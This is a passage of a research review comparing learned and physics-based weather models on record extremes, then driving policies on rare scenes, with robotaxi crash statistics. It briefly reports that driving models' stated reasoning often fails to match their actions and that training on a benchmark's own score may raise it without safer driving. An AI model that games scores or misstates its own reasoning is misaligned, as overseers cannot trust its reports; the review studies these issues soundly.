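The learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all days, but on the records HRES did better at nearly every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), especially short lead times. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if something capped the forecasts near the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected models that forecast probabilities to have the same problem, because those models train on the same data.

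### A mean against a single run

Some of this pattern would appear even if the models extrapolated perfectly. The learned models in this test are deterministic and give one value for each place and time. Training them on squared error makes that value an estimate of the conditional mean, whereas HRES simulates one possible future. Suppose ten cells each have a 10% chance of a heat record, and the average outcome in each is below the record. An ideal mean forecast contains no records, while a simulated future contains one on average, though perhaps in the wrong cell. The training loss therefore largely explains the low number of forecast records.

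Zhang and colleagues measured the errors only on days that turned out to be records, and selecting days by outcome would also make the errors grow with the margin. They knew of this problem, so they also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that scoring only the records favours HRES because a single run doesn't shrink toward the mean. This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the possible temperatures for a day average 38 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and the day reaches 41 °C. The mean forecast is 3 degrees too low. Single runs drawn from the same possibilities are also 3 degrees too low on average, because they don't depend on how the day turns out, and their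 mean squared error is larger, at 11.25 instead of 9. If HRES is closer on records, it must have better information about them, forecast extremes too readily, or share peculiarities with the data used as the truth.

There is some evidence that HRES forecasts extremes too readily. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the lead author of the critical study, scored the same set of forecasts for 2022 in several ways. HRES tended to do best when only observed records counted, while learned models generally did better on scores that also covered false alarms. Most of HRES's penalties came from false alarms, while most of the learned models' came from missed records.

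Scores differ in how heavily they penalize misses and false alarms. Suppose the record is 40 °C. One forecast is 39 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C (a miss), and another is 41 °C on a day that reaches 39 °C (a false alarm). Squared error computed only on record days gives the miss a penalty of 4 and ignores the false alarm. A threshold-weighted version of squared error, which Biegert and colleagues also used, gives the miss a penalty of 1 and the false alarm a penalty of 3.

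They also found that the models differed mainly in calibration, meaning whether their values were systematically too high or too low, and much less in how well they distinguished dangerous situations from ordinary ones. Poor calibration is easier to fix, since developers can adjust a finished model's output, as with logit adjustment. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical correction to HRES and the three learned models before comparing them. After this correction, the learned forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES did. But the correction was fitted to the same data it was tested on, so this result shows the best the forecasts could achieve.

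### Scoring a forecast of 41 °C

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. If 10 of an ensemble's 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. Forecasters score these probabilities with proper scoring rules, under which reporting the true probability gives the best average score.

The simplest is the Brier score, $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of a record and $o$ is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

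$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. If an analyst counts only the days with records, the second term disappears and the best forecast is $p = 1$ every day.

The Brier score ignores how far a record is exceeded. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, use a threshold-weighted score that includes the margin. For a record of 40 °C, it is

$$\int_{40}^{\infty} \big[F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\big]^2\, dz$$

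where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, $x$ is the actual temperature, and $\mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}$ is 1 if $x \le z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Their example is a forecast centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 degree, which puts the chance of a record at about 84%. If the day reaches 41 °C, the score works out at 0.23, and if it reaches 43 °C, it is 1.45. If it reaches only 38 °C, the score is 0.60, because the forecast gave too much probability to temperatures above 40 °C.

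A more cautious forecast, centred on 38 °C with the same spread, scores 2.98 if the day reaches 43 °C and almost 0 if it stays below the record. The hotter forecast looks far better when only record days are scored, but over all days it has the better average score only if more than about 28% of such days reach 43 °C, assuming the rest stay below the record.

### Ensembles against ensembles

Wessel and colleagues tested two learned ensembles, Google's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics ensemble on heat records over land in 2022. They also included a version of the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw model output.

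| Ensemble | Record heat above every member | Records observed per record forecast | Brier score for records, 72 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 39–45% | 1.48 | (baseline) |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% better |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 0.94–0.96 | 21% better |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% better |

The physics ensemble does much worse than WeatherNext 2 in the first column, mostly because its members are too close together. After a statistical correction spreads them out, it misses as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it then forecasts too many records, and its Brier score is clearly worse than those of the learned ensembles. The Brier score is better evidence because it counts every day, while the first column counts only days with records and slightly favours larger ensembles (WeatherNext 2 has 64 members and the physics ensemble has 50).

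These results contradict the expectation that probabilistic models would share the deterministic models' deficit, at least for heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested whether the advantage persists when events exceed the record by larger margins. They compared four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, with the physics ensemble, and measured the margin in standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes. For heat two days ahead, the learned ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better than the physics ensemble's at the record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it.

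The learned models' growing advantage on extreme heat has more to do with raising fewer false alarms than with better forecasts of the heat that occurs. At two standard deviations, the physics ensemble forecast such heat more than eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 cases that did occur, three of the four learned ensembles did worse than the physics ensemble. This isn't strong evidence against the learned models, because the sample is small, some cases may belong to the same heatwave, and an ensemble that forecasts extreme heat too often will score well on cases where it occurred. The evidence in favor of learned models is stronger for cold. Also at two standard deviations, WeatherNext 2 had an average penalty of 0.38 on the cold records that occurred, about half the physics ensemble's 0.74.

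For wind, the learned ensembles' advantage shrank at longer lead times and for events further beyond the record. Three of the four learned ensembles beat the physics ensemble at the record. But for ten-day forecasts of winds two standard deviations beyond it, two of those three, including WeatherNext 2, were about 5% worse than the physics ensemble. The fourth, a small model called GenCast-mini, was worse throughout.

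### Two versions of the truth

Wessel and colleagues found that the physics ensemble forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast far too many of the records broken by the largest margins. The two groups looked at different margins and also checked the forecasts against different data. Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5. Wessel and colleagues mainly used HRES-fc0, ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the moment an HRES forecast starts, which is more detailed than ERA5, especially in mountains. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appear in both.

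This disagreement can reverse a ranking. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the heat records that ERA5 shows for 2020 and measured the errors of the same two-day forecasts against each dataset:

| Forecast | Error measured against ERA5 | Error measured against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |

Pangu-Weather and FuXi also did better than HRES when both were scored against ERA5, and worse when both were scored against HRES-fc0. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. This is common practice, but it scores each model against the data closest to its own. They also scored HRES and versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, and HRES again did better. For temperature, this is weaker evidence for HRES than it seems, because HRES-fc0 shares HRES's resolution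 and physics.

The evidence for the wind deficit is stronger, because HRES had smaller errors than all three deterministic learned models on observed wind records, whichever dataset defined the records or measured the errors. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues looked only at cases where both HRES and a learned model had forecast a wind record, the learned model had smaller errors against ERA5.

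Weather stations offer a partly independent check. Wessel and colleagues compared the ensembles with readings from 5,778 stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. But 50–52% of the station records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Some of these misses probably occurred because the forecasts are averages over a grid cell, while a thermometer measures the temperature at one point.

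### Removing the strongest storms

These comparisons don't show whether a model can forecast an event that appears nowhere in its training data, since a local record may be ordinary weather elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by controlling the training data. They trained FourCastNet, a deterministic learned model, without any sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. Stronger storms have lower central pressure, so this removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones and, in total, a quarter of the data. As a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. Two more training sets left out strong storms in just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. With the full data, this made five training sets,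 and they trained five models on each.

They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below about 970 hPa. The models trained on the full data and the control models forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The models trained without strong tropical storms barely forecast pressures below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. All the models were tested on the same storms and trained with the same loss, so neither outcome selection nor the loss can explain the difference. This is good evidence that a model's outputs can move back toward the range in its training data. The models trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on ordinary weather and weaker storms, so average scores did not reveal the problem.

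Models trained without strong storms from only one ocean did much better there, and often forecast pressures well below 970 hPa. Strong storms outside the tropics, which form differently, were no substitute. If driving policies generalise similarly, recordings of burning vehicles in one city should help in another, but recordings of ordinary parked vans may not help much.

In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, the same group (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a real event. In April 2024, the area around Dubai averaged 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The highest value there in GraphCast's training data was 33 mm, but GraphCast forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. To find out how, the group trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped the rain from similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm, and its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above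 30 mm.

This shows that GraphCast's forecasts for Dubai depend on what it learned about other places. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because capping the rain both removes examples of heavy rain and falsely teaches the model that powerful storms produce only 30 mm.

GraphCast also underestimated five of the heaviest rainstorms in its test years, forecasting 30–60 mm when about 90 mm or more fell, although its training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to blurring, a tendency of learned models to smooth out small-scale detail. Selecting storms by how much rain fell (outcome selection) also favors cases where the forecast was too low, so only part of the shortfall is due to the model.

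Training on more data about rare events may improve forecasts of strong storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a learned ensemble whose training data includes a worldwide database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added cyclone data. The system can also produce up to 1,000 ensemble members instead of the usual 50, which makes it better at capturing rare events. Each member of a 50-member ensemble represents a 2% chance, so an ensemble that small can't accurately represent much rarer outcomes.

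### Deficits that remain

The dispute over heat records is mostly settled. Training a model to give one average value makes it forecast too few records, and ensembles trained to represent the range of outcomes largely avoid this problem. Selecting events by their outcome explains at least part of why errors grow with the margin by which a record is broken, though Zhang and colleagues' data can't show how much. The weaker results for extreme wind remain unresolved, as does FourCastNet's failure on storms stronger than any in its training data. Nobody has yet shown that a learned ensemble could forecast such storms if strong storms were removed from its training data.

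Both studies of ensemble forecasts cover only 2022, so a few large heatwaves may strongly influence the results. Van Velthoven and colleagues used grid cells 1.5 degrees wide (up to about 170 km), which average out local peaks and gusts. GenCast-mini's training data ended in 2018, while WeatherNext 2's ran through 2021, so weather that broke the 1979–2021 record in 2022 could be further outside the range of GenCast-mini's training data than of WeatherNext 2's. ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its physics ensemble, so the learned models' lead over the current version may be different.

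## Driving policies tested on rare scenes

A driving policy, unlike a weather forecast, affects the situations it faces next, so its small errors can build up. A policy trained by imitation can also score well by continuing whatever the car was already doing. Both problems occur in ordinary traffic but should be worse in rare scenes, where the training data has few recoveries to copy and continuing is often wrong.

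### Errors that compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, give the standard bound on how far small errors can grow. Suppose a policy makes $T$ decisions in a row, and in situations that the human driver would have reached, it chooses wrongly with probability $\epsilon$. Each moment costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the human driver's, then

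$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The chance of at least one mistake in $T$ decisions is at most $T\epsilon$. After the first mistake, the policy may be in a situation that its training data doesn't cover, and in the worst case it gets every remaining decision wrong. There are at most $T$ of these, so the expected number of mistakes is at most $T^2\epsilon$. If the policy always recovered immediately, it would be only about $T\epsilon$.

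A policy that makes ten decisions per second with an error rate of 0.001 would average 0.1 bad moments in a ten-second scene if it recovers immediately, and up to 10 if it doesn't. Without recovery, doubling the scene's length quadruples this upper bound. Policies usually do much better than the worst case, since a car a few centimetres off its path is still in a familiar position.

The bound also shows why an open-loop test can mislead, since the test measures something like $\epsilon$ but not whether the policy recovers from its errors. In a rare scene, $\epsilon$ is probably higher and recorded recoveries are even scarcer. A fleet with three recordings of burning vehicles probably has none of a driver who approached one too fast and then corrected.

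### Continuing the past motion

Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds once every 50 seconds, and the recording has ten frames per second. A policy that repeats the action from the previous frame is wrong in only 2 of 500 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends. Its average error is tiny, but it never starts to brake. Researchers call it causal confusion when a policy relies on something that accompanies the right action in the recordings but isn't the reason for it.

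Tang, Feng and colleagues, in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, call the result "driving by inertia". To test how much an end-to-end policy called VAD depends on its speed input, they falsified that input. In open-loop tests on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings, VAD's planned path was off by an average of 0.61 m with the correct speed and 5.54 m with the speed set to zero. In closed-loop tests in the simulator CARLA, the same false input cut VAD's success rate from 16.9% to 3.5%. Their own policy makes one of its two preliminary plans without using the car's motion to interpret the scene. It did somewhat better, but its success rate also fell, from 19.2% to 5.8%.

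This shows that both policies depend heavily on the speed input, but not that they ignore the scene. Any planner needs the car's speed, and an incorrect speed reading will lead to a bad plan even if the planner detects every obstacle. A better test for causal confusion would leave the speed input unchanged and alter the scene so that the car should no longer continue as it was.

Policies sometimes carry on when they shouldn't. In one scene from Tang and colleagues, VAD plans a path into a stopped vehicle. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, which introduced the rare-scene dataset KITScenes LongTail, found that two of the smaller models it tested often copied the car's past path and presented it as the future one. To measure how common this is, a tester could compare each plan with both the expert's path and the path the car would take if it kept its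 speed and direction. The usual scores compare it only with the expert's path.

### Scoring plans for rare scenes

Most open-loop tests score a plan by average displacement error, its average distance from the path the driver took. Xu and colleagues argue that this is a poor measure for WOD-E2E, whose 4,021 segments of 20 seconds show situations that make up less than 0.03% of Waymo's driving. If the recorded driver turned round in front of a burning vehicle, a plan to stop well short of it counts as an error of many metres. The error also doesn't depend on direction, so a plan that gives a cyclist an extra metre of room scores the same as one that passes a metre closer. The measure also rewards plans that simply continue the car's past motion. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which such plans, made without any camera images, did well on nuScenes.

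WOD-E2E instead uses a rater feedback score. At a critical moment in each segment, human raters choose three possible five-second paths, at least one of them good, and grade each out of 10. They deduct 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency, with further deductions at their discretion when a path has several faults. A policy's plan then earns the grade of a path that it stays close to. If it strays too far from a path with grade $s_{\text{rater}}$, the score falls to

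$$s_{\text{rater}} \times 0.1^{\,d-1}$$

where $d$ is the plan's distance from the path divided by the allowed distance, using whichever of the sideways and lengthwise ratios is larger. At 11 m/s (about 40 km/h) or faster, the allowed distances are 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise after three seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m after five. At lower speeds they shrink to as little as half of that. The final score uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and is never below 4.

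For example, if a path is graded 10, a plan that is 1.2 m to its side after three seconds scores 6.3 at that point, and one 1.5 m to its side scores 3.2. Several ways of handling a scene can therefore score well, but the score falls steeply just outside them, so a safe path that the raters didn't choose can score poorly.

Among 19 policies that developers submitted, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between rater scores and displacement errors. One policy had one of the lowest average displacement errors, 2.8 m, but a much lower rater score than most of the others. Rater scores vary little. Among the policies with published descriptions, a lightweight model using three cameras scored 7.54, and the best, a vision-language model called Poutine, scored 7.99.

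Under the grading rules, a path with one safety fault and no other problems gets an 8, so a policy that scores near 8 may still be making safety faults. The choice of moment may also raise scores. The raters' instructions specify a frame in which the car has already begun to react, and the policy receives the car's recent motion as input. A policy that only continues to brake could therefore appear to have detected the hazard.

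In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) checked whether plans for 151 of the WOD-E2E scenes created a danger that the expert's path didn't. Plans from their reconstruction of Poutine did so in 65% of scenes. Plans from another policy, RAP, did so in 51%, even though RAP had the larger displacement error (2.62 m, compared with 2.44 m). Among the tenth of plans with the highest rater scores, 40% still created such a danger.

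These percentages are much higher than the share of plans that would end in a crash, because the 32 kinds of threat include poor-quality driving and the annotators were told to flag any plausible future danger. Threats in the collision category appeared in 17% of Poutine's plans and 9% of RAP's. The most consistent annotators were three of the project's own researchers, who agreed on 79% of scenes. Outsiders found it hard to imagine the car's motion from a path drawn on an image. The method also can't credit a plan for being safer than the expert's.

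The two policies mostly added threats in the same scenes. Their sets of scenes overlapped by 73%, compared with about 40% if the policies had failed independently at the same rates. Something about those scenes causes trouble for both policies, but the overlap can't show whether the scenes are hard for any driver or just unlike the data both policies learned from.

All these results are open-loop, and a good open-loop score may not carry over to actual driving. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on driving models that fail at simple turns, reports that open-loop and closed-loop scores rank planners differently on nuPlan, a large planning benchmark. *WorkIng* (2026), which tests policies in highway work zones, points out that replaying a recording can't reveal a trade-off between safety and progress, because the recording fixes how far the car gets. Only a closed-loop test would expose a policy that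 avoids every collision by refusing to enter the work zone.

Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop results better than others. KITScenes LongTail compares each plan with several reference paths and gives 10 for driving like the expert, 7 for the right path at the wrong speed, 4 for a safe path that ignores the navigation instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash, with small deductions for discomfort. On simulated scenes, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with closed-loop driving scores, while displacement error had a correlation of −0.45 (negative because a larger error is worse). The new score therefore accounts for about 35% of the variation in closed-loop results (the square of the correlation) and displacement error for about 20%, far too little for either to replace a closed-loop test.

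### One policy on ordinary and rare scenes

Low scores on rare scenes may partly reflect how hard the scenes are. On KITScenes LongTail, the best model averaged 5.06 out of 10, but the expert's own driving scored only 5.93 after the researchers reduced it to simple steering and acceleration commands and ran those through a vehicle model. A fair test therefore needs ordinary scenes for comparison.

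*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is the closest thing to a matched comparison. It tests seven recent driving models on 200 short closed-loop routes built in CARLA. The routes form 100 pairs, each with a standard scenario and an unusual version of it. The road, starting position, traffic and destination are the same within a pair, according to *BLUE* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark. Success rates were 22.8% lower on average on the unusual routes.

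Most of the scene stays fixed, which is good evidence that the unusual element causes the drop, but unfamiliarity may not be the reason in every case. Some pairs add an irrelevant visual change that leaves the right action the same, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a failure there. Others add a crossing animal or block the road completely, which may require a harder manoeuvre. The unusual scenarios are also absent from the policies' training data, which makes them out of distribution as this report uses the term. The drop may be smaller for scenes that are merely rare.

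*nuReasoning* instead varies the training data. It trained the same kind of policy, nuVLA, on either NAVSIM's mostly ordinary driving or its own collection of 20,000 rare and difficult clips, then tested each version on both. The two tests use different scoring formulas, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training data | Score on nuReasoning | Score on NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | 52.6 | 82.0 |
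| nuReasoning, paths only | 65.0 | not reported |
| nuReasoning, paths and written reasoning | 73.1 | 72.7 |

nuVLA scores 12 points lower on rare scenes when it is trained on ordinary driving than when it is trained on rare scenes. Both versions are tested on the same scenes, so the difficulty of the test can't explain the gap. But on NAVSIM, the version trained on rare scenes scores 9 points lower than the other version, even though it also learned from written reasoning. Both gaps may be due to differences between the datasets in cameras, cities and recording methods, as well as in the kinds of scenes. Neither test is fully closed-loop.

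Turns provide a milder comparison, since about 75% of nuScenes consists of driving straight. In open-loop tests by Tang and colleagues, VAD's average error was 0.62 m when going straight and 0.91 m in turns, while their own policy's was 0.47 m and 0.63 m. They describe their policy as far more consistent, and its error did grow less in turns, by 34% compared with 47% for VAD. VAD's predicted collision rate fell from 0.33% to 0.18% in these turns, although it was 0.38% in a different selection of turns. Turns are also harder to predict than straight driving, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of rarity.

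UniAD, an end-to-end policy from 2023, has an average error of 0.73 m on nuScenes and 10.90 m on KITScenes LongTail. This comparison is even rougher, and much of the difference could come from the unfamiliar cameras or from scenes at over 100 km/h, where a small error in speed becomes a large error in position.

### Rule-based planners on the same scenes

If rare scenes are simply hard, planners that don't learn from data should also do worse on them. interPlan, a closed-loop benchmark from *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), can be used to test this. It has 80 scenarios, ten each of construction zones, accidents, jaywalking pedestrians, squeezing past a parked vehicle, overtaking one through the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. The researchers made them by modifying nuPlan scenes. When they searched nuPlan's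 own validation set for suitable scenarios, 28 of the 51 candidates had noisy objects, unsafe starting positions or simulated traffic that behaved unsafely, and another 13 involved only basic driving.

The planners in this benchmark receive the positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images, so it tests planning without perception. One of them, PDM-Closed, follows hand-written rules. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports that it scored about 92 out of 100 in closed-loop tests on ordinary nuPlan scenes. Its score on interPlan can't have been much above 50, because the maximum is 100 and a new rule-based planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) nearly doubled the best earlier rule-based score.

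PDM-Closed's rules weren't learned from data, so the rarity of these scenes in training data can't explain its drop of around 40 points or more. *RAD-LAD* attributes its planner's improvement to lane changes, planning toward a goal, and permission to relax some rules. This suggests that earlier planners failed partly because their designers hadn't given them the manoeuvres that rare scenes require. A hybrid of the new rule-based planner and a language-based learned planner scored 74.

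Rule-based planners can also fail on rare scenes, so a learned policy's low score on them does not by itself prove a training-data problem. Rules may not be a safe fallback either, because a rule-based planner that handles ordinary traffic well may have no rule for driving round an accident.

### More data, and rarer data

A remedy narrows the gap only if it improves driving in rare scenes more than in ordinary ones. Most studies of remedies test only rare scenes, so they can show that a policy improved there but not that the gap narrowed.

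The simplest remedy is to record more driving. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann et al., 2025) trained a simple policy on datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours and tested it both open-loop and closed-loop, to find how much extra data a developer needs for a given improvement, such as 5% better accuracy. But recording more driving yields little footage of rare scenes. If 0.03% of recorded driving is unusual, 16 hours contain about 17 seconds of unusual driving and 8,192 hours contain about two and a half hours, spread across every kind of unusual scene.

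Selecting rare scenes for training should therefore be more efficient, but the measured gains vary. In open-loop tests by Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on WOD-E2E raised its rater score from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving it more camera views added another 0.08, and generating several plans per scene added 0.09. In *nuReasoning*, capping work-zone clips at 20% of the training data lowered the open-loop score from 73.1 to 68.1. This suggests that the removed clips were useful, but the policy also had less training data overall.

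*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses closed-loop simulation to test the effect of training on data from rare events. Its system takes front-camera video of real unusual events, such as dashcam footage, and generates the side and rear views that a multi-camera policy might need. The researchers fine-tuned Alpamayo R1, an end-to-end NVIDIA model, on different combinations of data and tested it on 53 rare events. Higher scores are better.

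| Additional training data | Average score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen trajectories | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random, plus rare events with generated views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random, plus the same kind of rare events with real views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random, plus rare events with generated views from two sources | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Adding generated views worked nearly as well as adding real ones, which is useful because dashcam footage is plentiful. But about four fifths of the total improvement came from the random trajectories, so much of the original model's trouble in these scenes had little to do with a lack of rare examples. The model may have needed to adapt to the cameras or the type of data used in the test.

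The collision rates are also less precise than they look. Rates of 5.6% and 11.1% match one and two collisions in 18 cases, and the rates for individual categories fit the same total. If so, there were only two fewer collisions with the rare data, which is encouraging but could be due to chance.

The second source of rare events was Waymo's WOD-E2E. Adding it improved the scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones, but the score for complex intersections fell from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's data had 671 examples of cones or closures redirecting traffic and 62 of people directing it by hand, while Waymo's had 52 of the first kind and none of the second. Both sources counted as long-tail data for intersections, but they covered different kinds of intersection. This agrees with the cyclone experiments, in which strong storms from another ocean helped but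 strong storms of a different type didn't.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Reinforcement learning can address compounding errors directly, because it trains the policy on the results of its own mistakes. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran an influential early test at Waymo, described in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving, combining imitation with simple rewards for safe driving, and sorted the closed-loop test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easier scenarios, which the recordings covered well, and adding reinforcement learning reduced failures in the hardest ones by over 38%. This result shows that reinforcement learning helps in dangerous scenes, which may or may not be rare. The policy also planned from already detected objects instead of raw camera images.

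Many newer systems use reinforcement learning in a more limited way. *LaWanle* notes that most further training of end-to-end policies still uses recorded situations. The policy proposes a plan, receives a reward for it and moves on to another recording, without driving on from where its plan would have led. This can teach the policy to prefer better plans, but gives it no practice recovering from its own errors.

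The choice of reward also matters. Xu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning improved both Poutine and another model, AutoVLA, but Poutine gained much more. Poutine's reward was the rater score, while AutoVLA's was displacement error. Even Poutine's gain appears small. Sun and colleagues' reconstruction, which matches the version before reinforcement learning, scored 7.89, compared with 7.99 for the finished model. Training on the test's own score also makes that score less informative, since the policy may learn to raise it without driving more safely.

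### Models that reason before driving

Reasoning models describe the scene and the planned maneuver in text before they produce a path. The idea is that a model never trained to drive around a burning vehicle may still have learned from text and images that fires are dangerous. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reported up to 12% better planning accuracy in challenging cases than a version that outputs only paths. It also used reinforcement learning to make the model's actions more consistent with its reasoning.

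In open-loop tests on KITScenes LongTail, models' actions often disagreed with their reasoning. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* compared the steering and acceleration that ten models described with the paths they produced. Depending on the model, all four actions in a scene matched only 3% to 50% of the time, though this is a strict standard because one mismatch counts as a failure. For the four models designed for driving, 56% to 77% of individual actions matched.

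For most models, the written reasoning was better than the driving. Eight of the ten scored higher when the researchers ignored the planned path and had a simple vehicle model carry out the actions described in the text. The exceptions were two later versions of Alpamayo, which also drove best in the test. Their paths were usually better than their explanations, and the newer version's actions fully matched its reasoning in only 14% of scenes.

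The researchers also blocked or removed the reasoning in the four driving models. Scores changed by less than 0.2 points out of 10, and three of the four models scored slightly higher. In the two Alpamayo models, turning the reasoning into nonsense had only a moderate effect on the path. A policy's correct statement that the vehicle ahead is on fire and that it should turn round is therefore weak evidence that it will turn round.

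The same study claims that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes than other end-to-end models. Three of the four driving models that reason did score higher than all three that don't, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored lower than two of those three. The models also differ in their training data and design. Since removing the reasoning hardly changes the scores, most of the better models' advantage must come from something else.

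Reasoning may help during training. In *nuReasoning*'s open-loop tests, training nuVLA on written reasoning as well as paths raised its score from 65.0 to 73.1, even though the model wrote nothing while planning. All versions learned from the same clips, so this is better evidence for a benefit than comparisons between unrelated models. A version that wrote out its reasoning before planning scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for a similar version that didn't, and took 1.7 seconds per plan instead of 0.2. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 24 m in 1.7 seconds.

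## Crash records and incidents of deployed driving systems

Robotaxis must handle whatever happens on the road, not just the scenes researchers choose for a benchmark. In the United States, their operators must report crashes to the federal government. The resulting public record is large and mostly favourable, but only Waymo's part of it can be compared with human drivers, and Waymo's system is a hybrid.

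### One company's record

Tesla's and Wayve's systems are end-to-end, while Waymo's is a hybrid, according to Understanding AI. Comparing crash rates requires knowing how far the cars drove, which companies don't have to disclose. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's release *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Tesla, Wayve and Zoox therefore have no comparable crash rate.

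When a Waymo car does something wrong, the cause may be the learned model, a hand-written rule, the map or a person advising the car remotely, so the incident is not direct evidence about end-to-end policies. Waymo's low crash rate also doesn't show that an end-to-end policy would do as well without Waymo's checks.

### Crashes per mile

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the institute's release, is the most careful independent comparison of robotaxi and human crashes. The comparison was difficult mainly because robotaxi operators and human drivers report very different things. Until 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot, whereas human drivers fail to report over half of their crashes to the police.

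Teoh and colleagues identified 977 separate incidents in 1,692 federal records for July 2021 to December 2024. Of these, 736 were crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. From the operators' descriptions, they judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported 159 of these crashes to the police. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles.

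Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. The judgement about reporting is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis. Weighting each city's human rate by the miles Waymo drove there gives a ratio of about 0.33, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the result.

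In its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The first reduction corresponds to about 183 crashes instead of 1,024, and the second to about 3 instead of 58. If we treat the human rates as exactly known, the 95% interval is about 79% to 85% for the first reduction and about 85% to 99% for the second.

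The two comparisons agree closely on the overall reduction in injury crashes, but they get there from very different estimates of how often humans crash:

| Area | Human injury crashes per million miles, institute's study | Same, Waymo's page | Reduction, institute's study | Reduction, Waymo's page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 76% | 90% |
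| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 77% | 65% |
| All areas | 1.49 | 3.77 | 81% | 82% |

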